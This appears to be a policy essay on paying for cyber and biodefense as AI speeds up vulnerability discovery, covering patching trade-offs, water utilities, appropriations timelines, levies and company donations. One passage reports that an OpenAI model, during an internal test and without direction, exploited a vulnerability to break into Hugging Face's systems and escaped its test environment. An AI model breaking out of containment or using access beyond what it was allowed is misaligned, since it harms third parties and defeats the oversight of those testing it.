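Within a week in November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expects more outages as companies and agencies upgrade old systems (Slashdot, *US Intelligence Chief Predicts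 More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades*, 2026).

The evidence that hurried patching caused any of these outages is thin. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a report that bank executives and the NSA had traced the outages to rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found. The Washington Sun published that report, citing three anonymous sources, according to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026). Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

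Hurried patching can still be the right choice. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance each week of losing $10 million through an open flaw. Waiting a week to patch it then costs $100,000 on average. If a week of testing cuts the chance of a $2 million outage from 10 percent to 3 percent, it saves $140,000 on average, so the bank should test first. But if AI doubles the chance of an attack, waiting costs $200,000 and the bank should install the fix at once. This sensible choice would lead to more outages, though better automated testing would reduce them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials warned of the same trade-off after the outages.

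Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times reporter, warned that organizations are under heavy pressure to patch faster, which makes fixes more likely to break things. According to McAfee, she put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average start using a flaw a week before its fix comes out. But that average covers only flaws that attackers exploit, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. An organization that can tell which few flaws attackers are likely to exploit can rush those fixes and test the rest properly.

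### HAWK and Log4j

A flaw costs least when somebody finds it before anyone depends on the system. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to resist attacks from future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

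Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI model Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000 in model use. The researcher working with it was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. The model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on, which would let an attacker break the smallest version in about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28, 2026. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

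Nobody had to install a patch, because nobody was using HAWK. Researchers could also confirm the result easily by running the attack. Anthropic's other result that day was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. That attack is still too slow to run in practice. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct.

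Flaws can be expensive to fix in software that people already use, as happened with Log4j, a free tool that records what a program is doing. A researcher reported a severe flaw to its volunteer maintainers in November 2021, and they released a fix about two weeks later. But thousands of products contained copies of Log4j, often without their owners knowing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, found that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on the response. At $100 an hour, that is $3.3 million, or 33 times what it cost to find the weakness in HAWK. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

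The same problem came back in October 2026. Zorz (2026) reported in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Brotli, software that compresses web data. Node.js, which runs many websites, released fixed versions, but other software that includes Brotli needed its own updates.

Using AI to review new code and new standards before release is therefore one of the best uses of defense money. A thousand reviews as expensive as HAWK's would cost $100 million. They would not secure the software and equipment already in use, which account for most of the cost of cyber defense.

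### Small utilities, hospitals and volunteers

The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, and 97 percent of them serve small or midsized communities, according to *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Many have only a handful of employees, none of whom work on security. Federal law requires larger systems to assess their cyber risks, but these assessments are voluntary for the smallest systems.

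In the summer of 2026, hackers whom officials linked to Iran attacked water systems in about a dozen states. They found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in and locked the operators out. Workers in two New Jersey towns had to turn valves by hand, and Braham, Minnesota, shut down its well and treatment plant for several hours. The hackers didn't need any newly discovered flaws. Gottheimer's office says that CISA found critical vulnerabilities in more than one in ten water systems, and that over 80 percent of those vulnerabilities included software flaws known since before 2017. These utilities are failing to fix known problems, so using AI to find more flaws would help them very little.

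Hospitals have more staff, but they have old medical devices and can't easily shut down systems that doctors are using. Downtime endangers patients, which gives ransomware gangs leverage. A 2023 attack forced two New Jersey hospitals to divert ambulances and postpone operations, and restoring their systems took weeks.

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that banks, governments and AI companies use. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) describes how unpaid people do most of the security work for software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. The group that catalogs security flaws for the OpenJS Foundation stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October 2026 so its members could rest. No emergency came up during the break, and September was still a record month, with 34 published flaws. But the Brotli flaw and another in PHP appeared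 later in October. If they had appeared during the break, users would have depended on exhausted volunteers agreeing to come back early.

Most recent private help pays for AI use rather than people. Anthropic's effort includes up to $100 million in usage credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source organizations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. One House bill on AI would, according to Cybersecurity Dive, have CISA give grants to American developers of critical open-source software, which is where the backlog is.

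### What $100 million buys

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representative Gottheimer introduced in September 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to leading AI models and technical help using them. According to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026), the bill would authorize $100 million for 2027 through 2031 and give priority to nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators. Congress has not passed the bill or appropriated money for it.

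The bill also covers hospitals, power companies and other infrastructure. The table shows what $100 million would buy if all of it went to water systems. The AI review is assumed to cost $1,000 in model use. The technician costs $150,000 a year, including travel, and visits 50 utilities. The repair package includes a firewall, secure remote access and several days of installation. The penetration test costs $80,000, about what CISA would save for each test it stopped doing.

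| Use of the money | Cost per utility | Utilities reached | Share of all water systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $667 | 150,000 | 100% |
| AI review | $1,000 | 100,000 | 67% |
| One visit from a technician | $3,000 | 33,000 | 22% |
| Repair package | $25,000 | 4,000 | 3% |
| Penetration test | $80,000 | 1,250 | 1% |

Equal shares would come to $133 per utility each year, which is too little to be useful. A better plan would concentrate on the roughly 15,000 systems with critical vulnerabilities. An AI review and one visit for each would cost $60 million in total and leave about $2,700 per utility for equipment. That could pay for a basic firewall but not new pump controllers.

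The bill's emphasis on AI models is only partly right for these utilities. A model could help an employee identify which old flaws matter and write instructions for fixing them, but someone still has to disconnect the pump from the open internet. In testimony to a House science subcommittee, Nicole Tisdale recommended funding both AI tools for small utilities and "circuit riders", specialists who travel between rural utilities. The circuit riders would probably do more good at first because they can fix the flaws they find.

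The Trump administration is running a pilot with little public money. Project Watershed 250, which began in Texas on August 31, 2026, connects water utilities for six months with companies that test and strengthen their defenses. The 13 firms providing services include Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and the security company Dragos, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reported that the firms volunteered their help. The White House wants to find out what works and then expand it. Critics told CyberScoop that the pilot has no significant budget, and utilities may still be unable to pay for repairs or keep the service after six months.

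The Water Watch Center, another donated effort, already covers a wider area. Run by the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers, it provides free monitoring and advice to rural utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The center pays security firms for the work, so its reach depends on how much money it can raise.

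The Biden administration issued a rule requiring states to audit water systems' cyber defenses. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew it after several Republican-led states challenged it in court. The audits would have identified weaknesses, but the rule gave utilities no money to fix them. An adequate plan needs to include both audits and money for repairs.

### The cost of larger repairs

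Many of the worst flaws come from older programming languages such as C, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Safer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors automatically. About 70 percent of the more than 90 public vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team reported similar shares years earlier.

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed using AI to convert 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust by 2030 for $100 million, or $1 a line. Converting the code by hand would cost $20 a line, or $2 billion, if each developer cost $200,000 a year and converted 10,000 lines in that time. The AI estimate is plausible for the conversion itself, but maintainers, who are already overloaded, would have to review the new code and agree to use it. Safer languages such as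 Rust also don't prevent mistakes in logic, such as a flaw in the encryption software wolfSSL that would have let attackers impersonate a bank's website.

Google took a cheaper approach with Android, writing most new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, partly because developers had already found many of the flaws in the old code. AI weakens the case for leaving old code alone, since it keeps finding flaws that people had missed for years.

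Replacing old equipment is slower and more expensive. In 2020 Congress told small telephone and internet companies to remove Chinese equipment it considered a security risk, and provided $1.9 billion to reimburse them. The Federal Communications Commission found that the job would cost $4.98 billion, and Congress didn't cover the difference until December 2024. Among water systems, the most urgent are the roughly 50,000 that serve communities all year. Assuming new controllers and installation cost $50,000 per system, the total would be $2.5 billion, though large cities would pay far more and many villages less.

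The Biden administration's 2025 budget proposed $800 million to bring about 2,000 poorly funded hospitals up to basic security standards, or about $400,000 per hospital, but Congress never enacted the proposal. In January 2025, the health department also proposed stricter security rules for the whole health industry, which it expected to cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. Hospitals, clinics and insurers would have paid most of that.

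Quantum-resistant cryptography has the longest lead time. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that now protect most internet traffic. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. That year, the White House estimated that moving federal systems, excluding national security systems, to the replacements would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. There is no reliable estimate for private companies.

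The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for when this work has to begin. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until a quantum computer can break it. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

How long data must stay secret matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes ten, the hospital is already late unless a capable quantum computer is at least 30 years away. Extra money can speed up the switch, but it can't protect data that attackers have already copied.

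The table adds up the programs that would probably need public money.

| Program | Total ($ billion) | Likely lead time | Per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming and fixing Anthropic's open-source findings | 0.2 | 1–2 years | 0.1–0.2 |
| Converting 100 million lines of code | 0.1–2 | About 5 years | 0.02–0.4 |
| Basic security for 2,000 hospitals | 0.8 | 2–3 years | 0.4 |
| New controllers for 50,000 water systems | 2.5 | About 5 years | 0.5 |
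| A technician's visit to every water system each year | – | 2–3 years to hire and train | 0.45 |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography in federal agencies | 7.1 | Until about 2035 | 0.65 |

The items listed above would cost between $2.1 billion and $2.6 billion a year while all are running. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend about that much on capital expenditure in a day. Agencies may already be paying for part of the encryption work from their existing budgets, so the new money needed could be somewhat less. But the list omits schools, power companies and most of the private sector. It also omits the largest upgrades, such as modernizing air traffic control, for which Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025 and the Transportation Department said it would need roughly $20 billion more.

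A shortage of staff would limit deployment more than a shortage of money. Visiting 150,000 water systems once a year would take 3,000 technicians, more people than CISA employed in March 2026. Training them would take years, and many could earn more at private employers such as banks.

### Whether defenders come out ahead

Anthropic expects AI to favor defenders eventually, because developers will catch most flaws before they release software. It admits that the period before then is more dangerous, when flaws are quick to find but slow to fix. The company sells tools that find and fix flaws, but its reasoning is sound for new software, because developers can check code as often as they like before release and attackers can't exploit flaws that have already been fixed.

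The value of fixing flaws in software already in use depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same ones. RAND studied a collection of secret vulnerabilities in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6 percent of them in a year. At that rate, defenders could fix hundreds of flaws without fixing most of those that attackers held. AI probably raises the overlap, since both sides can run similar models on the same code. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and takes them as a sign that other people find and fix flaws still waiting in the queue. A higher overlap increases both the value of each fix and the danger of delaying it.

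The lead times suggest that well-run organizations can keep up with attackers. If it takes a month to confirm a serious flaw, two weeks to fix it and 55 days for half of organizations to install the patch, the total is about 100 days. Open-weight models take four to seven months to match the leading ones at hacking, so defenders would have a margin of a few weeks to a few months if they get the leading models first and start at once. The slowest 8 percent of organizations would still be exposed after a year.

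Publishing a fix also speeds up attackers, because they can work out the flaw from the change in the code, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. An organization that installs the patch within hours is safer than before, but one that takes months may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. Faster discovery therefore helps Google and large banks but can leave a small water utility worse off, unless somebody pays for the utility's repairs.

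AI could narrow that difference by doing more of the repair work. Models can already write and test many fixes, and software that updates automatically can install them without human help. But a pump controller from the 1990s may have no manufacturer left to issue an update, in which case someone has to drive out and replace it.

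## How quickly money can move and who could pay

The ordinary federal budget process takes about two to three years to get from an agency's idea to a signed contract, while open-weight models catch up with leading models at hacking in four to seven months. Congress has approved emergency money in as little as 11 days, but only after a crisis had begun. AI companies can help within weeks, though most of what they have offered defenders so far is access to their own models.

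### From an idea to a contract

For a program to start in fiscal year 2028, an agency should have begun planning it in the spring of 2026. The table shows the schedule if everyone meets the deadlines. The last two stages vary widely in length, so their figures are rough estimates.

| Stage | Scheduled dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The agency plans and prices the program | April to early September | 5 |
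| The White House reviews the plan and sets the budget request | September to early February | 5 |
| Congress debates and passes the appropriation | February to September 30 | 8 |
| The budget office releases the money and the agency writes a spending plan | From October 1 | 1–2 |
| The agency invites bids and signs a contract | After that | 3–12 |
| Total | | 22–32 |

Contracting can take far longer. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office looked at 129 contracts for weapons systems and found that the time from inviting bids to signing ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

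Congress rarely finishes its appropriations bills on time. It last passed all the regular ones by the deadline for fiscal year 1997. A seven-month delay, like the one homeland security had in 2026, brings the total time to between 29 and 39 months.

The delay before an appropriation comes on top of the lead time *T*, which starts only when money is available. Let *B* be the time from the decision to act until the money is available, and *d* how long before the capability appears the government makes that decision. The head start *h* is then *d* − *B*, so protection is ready in time only if

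*d* ≥ *B* + *T* − *L*.

Suppose the capability spreads within six months of appearing, and a cyber defense takes nine months to contract and install. If an appropriation takes the ordinary 18 months, the government has to decide to fund the defense 21 months before the capability appears. If emergency money arrives in one month, it can decide four months before. For a vaccine that takes ten years, emergency money shortens the lead time only from 11 years to a little over nine and a half. Fast money therefore helps most with defenses that are quick to build, while a vaccine program depends much more on steady funding.

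### Homeland security in 2026 and 2027

Congress can run months behind its budget calendar, as it did with the 2026 homeland security bill, which funds CISA. The House committee approved its version in June 2025, but Senate Republicans didn't release theirs until December 19, according to fedbudgetguy's *Homeland Security Appropriations*. By then a government-wide shutdown had taken up the first 43 days of the fiscal year.

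In January 2026 negotiators agreed to give CISA $2.6 billion for the year. The bill included $20 million for critical positions, split evenly among five programs such as threat hunting, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026). At $200,000 per employee, the $20 million would pay for about 100 people.

CISA then had to wait three more months because the two parties were fighting over immigration enforcement, which the same bill funds. The department's funding lapsed on February 14 and resumed on April 30, when Congress passed a version that left out the two main immigration agencies. Counting a short lapse at the start of February, the department was shut down for about 120 of the fiscal year's first 212 days. Essential staff kept working, but CISA had only five months left to commit a full year's money, most of which expires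 on September 30.

The 2027 budget process also began late. The president's request was due by law on the first Monday in February but came in April. The House Appropriations Committee approved a $65 billion homeland security bill on June 11, according to Bloomberg Government's *Next DHS Spending Bill Gets House Republicans’ Panel Approval* (2026). Neither chamber finished a full-year bill before October.

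Congress took six weeks to pass even a stopgap. The House voted 220 to 205 on July 21 to fund the government through December 4 (Michigan Public, *House votes to extend government funding*, 2026). In early August the Senate approved a package lasting into December (Fortune, 2026), and the House cleared the stopgap on September 1 (Heckman, *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, 2026). The stopgap runs to December 11 and extends until then a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Companies rely on that law for protection against lawsuits when they warn each other about attacks.

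By late November, Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, was predicting another stopgap until February or March rather than full-year bills (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). On December 8, the House committee released a measure with full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap to March 19, 2027 for the other agencies, including CISA and the health department. If it passes, CISA will go at least five and a half months into another fiscal year without a regular budget.

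A continuing resolution keeps CISA's funding at the 2026 rate of about $217 million a month, more than the $200 million a month in the House bill. But managers can't safely spend the difference, because Congress may still settle on the lower figure for the whole year. Continuing resolutions also normally forbid agencies to start anything they had no money for the year before, unless Congress writes in an exception. Without one, a new grant program for water utilities would have to wait, even if it was urgent.

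### The push to restore CISA's money

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during an internal test. The model exploited a software vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing it, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, according to *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026).

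Eight days later, Politico reported that a growing number of Republicans wanted to rehire CISA's staff and restore its funding. Raw Story's *Republicans scramble to rescue security agency after gutting it to appease Trump* (2026) summarized the article, which linked the change to the OpenAI incident. One of these Republicans was Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas, who had once voted to stop CISA from paying its director's salary but now called the agency a valuable defensive system that "nobody pays attention to". The summary mentions no bill or dollar amount, and more than four months later CISA was still running on stopgap funding. This suggests that a frightening incident can change minds within days, but that appropriating money takes much longer.

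Some state election officials said that CISA's renewed support in September came too late for them to prepare for the November midterms (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). Staff cuts had already weakened the working relationships that this support depends on.

Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is in line to lead the Senate homeland security committee, wants to reverse the cuts. Representative Bennie Thompson, who is set to lead the House committee, promised to speed up hiring, extend the grant program for states and cities, and do more for water utilities (Starks 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Experts interviewed for *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller 2026) also expect the party to revive cybersecurity grants for struggling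 local utilities.

Neither committee controls appropriations, so these are plans to write laws and apply pressure. Returning CISA to its 2025 budget would take $268 million more than it got for 2026. That is a small sum by federal standards, but President Trump would have to sign the bill. In *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline*, Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) thought Democrats were more likely to choose a short extension and negotiate the full-year budget once they had control. In that case, new money could arrive in spring 2027 at the earliest. If the negotiations fail, the next regular opportunity is the fiscal year that begins in October 2027.

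### Emergency money

Congress moves much faster when an emergency is under way, although its speed varies a great deal.

| Emergency | White House proposal | Became law | Days | Sum ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu | April 28, 2009 | June 24, 2009 | 57 | 7.7 |
| Ebola | November 5, 2014 | December 16, 2014 | 41 | 5.4 |
| Zika | February 22, 2016 | September 29, 2016 | 220 | 1.1 |
| COVID-19, first law | February 24, 2020 | March 6, 2020 | 11 | 8.3 |
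| SolarWinds break-in | January 14, 2021 | March 11, 2021 | 56 | 1.65 |

Russian hackers had used an update from the software company SolarWinds to get into federal agencies. Congress quickly provided $650 million for CISA and $1 billion for a fund that replaces old government computer systems, as part of a much larger COVID-19 relief law. President-elect Biden had proposed $9 billion for that fund.

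Zika received the least money of the four disease outbreaks, and Congress took the longest to approve it, largely because the parties fought over whether the money could go to Planned Parenthood, a provider of contraception and abortions. Supplemental funding depends on how frightened lawmakers are and what else they are fighting about, neither of which has much to do with how long a defense takes to build.

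Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, shows how quickly the government can sign contracts once it has the money. The administration announced the program on May 15, 2020, seven weeks after the relief law that supplied most of its first $10 billion. The budget had grown to roughly $18 billion by the end of the year. In July the government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. It paid other companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so that production wouldn't delay a successful vaccine. Officials used flexible agreements that are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules.

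Moving that quickly meant paying for some vaccines that did not succeed. Four of the six vaccines in the program eventually got US authorization, one of them not until 2022. The other two, from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi with GSK, had contracts worth up to $3.3 billion. That was still much less than a longer pandemic would have cost. But the program could start so quickly because scientists had already spent years working on mRNA and related coronaviruses, and emergency money can't make up for a lack of earlier research once a crisis has begun.

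### Money set aside in advance

Congress created Project BioShield's ten-year, $5.6 billion fund so that spending wouldn't have to depend on the yearly budget or wait for a crisis. In November 2004 the health department awarded the fund's first large contract, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, to VaxGen, a small California company. VaxGen would be paid only on delivery. It ran into technical problems, missed a deadline to start a trial, and lost the contract two years later.

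Congress created BARDA in December 2006 to pay for product development, because a guaranteed buyer does little for a company that can't afford to finish its product. Congress also moved or canceled about $2.3 billion of the reserve's $5.6 billion over the decade, partly to fund BARDA and pandemic flu work. Some of those uses were sensible, but they showed companies that Congress could change a ten-year promise in any year.

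Congress can also put money in a contingency fund, which an official can release by declaring an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's disaster fund gets around $20 billion a year, so hurricane relief usually doesn't have to wait for a new law. The equivalent funds for disease and cyberattacks are much smaller. The Public Health Emergency Fund has existed since 1983 but held $57,000 when Zika arrived. A newer CDC reserve started with $50 million in 2019, and the health department drew $105 million from it in the first weeks of COVID-19. For cyberattacks, a 2021 law set aside $20 million a year through 2026, available when the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident.

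Lawmakers keep contingency funds small because an idle balance looks like spare money and because releasing it gives up some of their control. Like supplementals, these funds become available only after an incident, because a declaration requires one. An official could not use them to prepare for a capability that a lab expects in six months unless Congress wrote the trigger differently. A law could, for example, release money when government testers find that a model has passed a set threshold in hacking or biology. That would give defenders the whole diffusion lag to prepare, but the release would depend on a test that developers and testers may interpret differently.

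Governments can also commit to buying something that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. Manufacturers would get a higher price for early doses if they agreed to sell later doses to poor countries for no more than $3.50 each. The first children received the vaccine in December 2010, and the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues credited the program with reaching more than 150 million children. Because the vaccines were already close to the market in 2007, the program is good evidence that such a promise can expand production but much weaker evidence that it can lead to an invention.

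In 2023 the European Commission agreed to pay €160 million a year to keep factories ready to make up to 325 million vaccine doses annually in an emergency. That is about 50 euro cents per dose of yearly capacity, and it does not buy the doses themselves. The factories would still need a vaccine to make, but production would not have to wait for construction.

A prize can do a similar job for software. In August 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws, with $29.5 million in prizes, about 1 percent of CISA's yearly budget. In the final, two years later, the systems found 86 percent of the flaws the organizers had planted and fixed 68 percent, and the finalists agreed to release their tools for free. Two years is still long compared with the diffusion lag, and the winners then had to persuade overworked maintainers to use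 the tools.

### Taxpayers

Closing the gap in medical countermeasures would take about $11 billion a year, and the cyber repairs priced earlier would take another $2.1 billion to $2.6 billion. The total is roughly $13.5 billion, or $40 per US resident. That would add about 0.2 percent to federal spending, so the country could afford it from general taxation. General taxation also suits a public good, because everyone benefits from the good and nobody can opt out of paying for it.

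Politicians who want to be reelected have good reason to delay spending on preparedness, even when waiting costs the public much more. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with election results in a 2009 study and found that voters rewarded presidents' parties for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Public funding would also make taxpayers cover a risk that AI companies help create and profit from, which is the main argument for a levy.

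### A levy on AI

A levy of just under 2 percent on the $730 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would raise the whole $13.5 billion. If the levy applied only to investment inside the United States, the rate would have to be about 2.6 percent. Raising the same amount from OpenAI and Anthropic alone would require a rate of around 15 percent on what they pay for computing. A broad base keeps the rate low, but much of the money would come from investment in cloud storage and advertising systems that add little to the risk.

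The best-known proposals for collecting money from AI companies have aims other than defense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that AI companies might hand over 3 percent of their revenue from models, to share the gains if AI eliminates many jobs. Three percent of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion would be about $1 billion, or 40 percent of CISA's budget. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed later in 2025 that AI companies pay into a fund for workers and infrastructure. Either scheme could pay for defense, but defense would have to compete for the money with displaced workers, a large and sympathetic group. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats have signaled plans to investigate AI companies and regulate them more tightly. Regulation can make companies pay for their own safeguards,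 but it doesn't fund defenses elsewhere, such as repairs at a water utility.

Britain has tried something similar with gambling. Since April 2025, betting companies have paid a levy of between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of what they win from customers toward research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. It replaced voluntary donations, which critics thought gave the industry too much influence over research into its own products.

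There are good objections to an AI levy. Z.ai and Moonshot, whose open-weight models worry security researchers most, would pay nothing unless they used American data centers. Companies could build more of their data centers abroad, though electricity costs would probably affect that decision more than a 2 percent levy. A levy on investment would also raise the least money after a boom ended, when the models already released would still be just as dangerous.

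Collecting a defense levy doesn't guarantee that the government will spend it on protection. From 1983 to 2014, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a fund for a permanent waste site. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, and the country still has no site. Congress could also cut ordinary appropriations by the amount the levy raises. A law could require that existing budgets stay level, but a later Congress could repeal it.

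### AI companies' gifts

AI companies can commit resources faster than governments can. Anthropic announced up to $100 million in usage credits for defenders on the day it revealed Mythos Preview in April 2026. Representative Gottheimer's bill would authorize the same sum over five years, but it still needs to pass both chambers and then get an appropriation.

The announced totals are large, but little of the money is cash.

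| Commitment | Announced | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for defenders of essential services | September 2026 | $1 billion | Mostly subsidized models, training and support |
| Anthropic, credits for defenders | April 2026 | Up to $100 million | Use of its models |
| Anthropic, open-source groups | April 2026 | $4 million | Donations |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, British biosecurity lab | October 2026 | Up to £200 million | Credits and model access |
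| OpenAI's foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion | Grants for health research and protection against AI's risks, with no fixed schedule |

Companies value credits at the price customers pay. If serving a model costs a company half that price, $1 billion of credits costs it $500 million, or less if the computers would otherwise be idle. A hospital that would have bought the access anyway still saves the full price. But recipients can't use credits to pay technicians or software maintainers, so Anthropic's $4 million in cash matters more to those workers than its $100 million in credits.

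OpenAI's foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, could become a major funder. When it made the $25 billion commitment, it owned about a quarter of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. But much of the $25 billion will go to curing diseases, and even the full amount would cover the $13.5 billion gap for less than two years. The foundation's wealth also consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so it would have the least to give if the company did badly, and it may hesitate to fund work that embarrasses the company. OpenAI itself has invested smaller sums in biodefense. In November 2025, for example, it led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, a startup that wants to develop countermeasures as fast as AI creates new threats.

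One risk of donations is that recipients come to depend on the donor. In 2021 Microsoft promised the US government $150 million of free help with security upgrades. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the offer was partly a sales strategy. Once agencies had installed the upgrades, switching to a competitor was expensive and disruptive, so they began paying when the free period ended. A small utility that builds its defenses around free access to one company's model could end up in the same position, with less money and no purchasing department. Donors could reduce the risk by giving cash, or credits that work with any developer's model.

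Gifts can also displace public money. A 2010 study by Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments of developing countries cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health aid they received. Congress is in a different position from those governments but faces a similar temptation. An administration that wants a smaller CISA can point to the 13 companies helping Texas water utilities for free. But the companies can stop at any time, and rebuilding the public program would then take the usual two to three years.

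### Foundations and insurers

Philanthropy has had more influence on biodefense than its size suggests. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, each pledged $150 million to CEPI in January 2022, together about a fifth of what CEPI raised that spring. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had given more than $200 million for biosecurity by 2025. Spread over ten years, that is about $20 million a year, or 0.2 percent of what the US government spends on biodefense. But foundations can decide in weeks, and they can pay for work that no agency is responsible for, such as better masks or free software for screening DNA orders. Cybersecurity attracts fewer donors. One of the largest gifts was a $100 million pledge in 2024 from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist.

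A donor's money can disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, counted pandemic prevention among its priorities and had committed about $160 million by September 2022. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honor many of its grants, and some groups worried that they would have to return money they had already received.

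Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses. Companies worldwide pay about $15 billion a year for cyber insurance, and insurers often refuse customers who lack basic protections such as a second login step. This improves security without public money, but it doesn't reach the utilities and clinics that can't afford a policy. Insurers also don't want to cover the worst cases. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from ordinary cyber policies.

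A government could also make insurers pay for shared defenses. In the Australian state of New South Wales, insurers cover almost three-quarters of the cost of the fire services and pass that cost on in premiums. People without insurance get the same service but contribute much less, and the higher premiums encourage others to drop their policies. Even a 10 percent charge on every cyber insurance policy in the world would raise only $1.5 billion a year.

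Insurance has worked poorly for pandemics. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that gave poor countries up to $425 million of cover. Investors would lose their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo later killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid out $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, more than three months after the first reports from Wuhan, and the bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

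## Economic models of how much to spend on defense

Most economic models support spending more on preparedness than governments do now, but their estimates of how much more vary widely. In one model of the risk that AI causes human extinction, the best level of spending ranges from nothing to almost 30 percent of GDP a year, depending mainly on the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it. Nobody has measured either.

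### Expected loss and the last dollar

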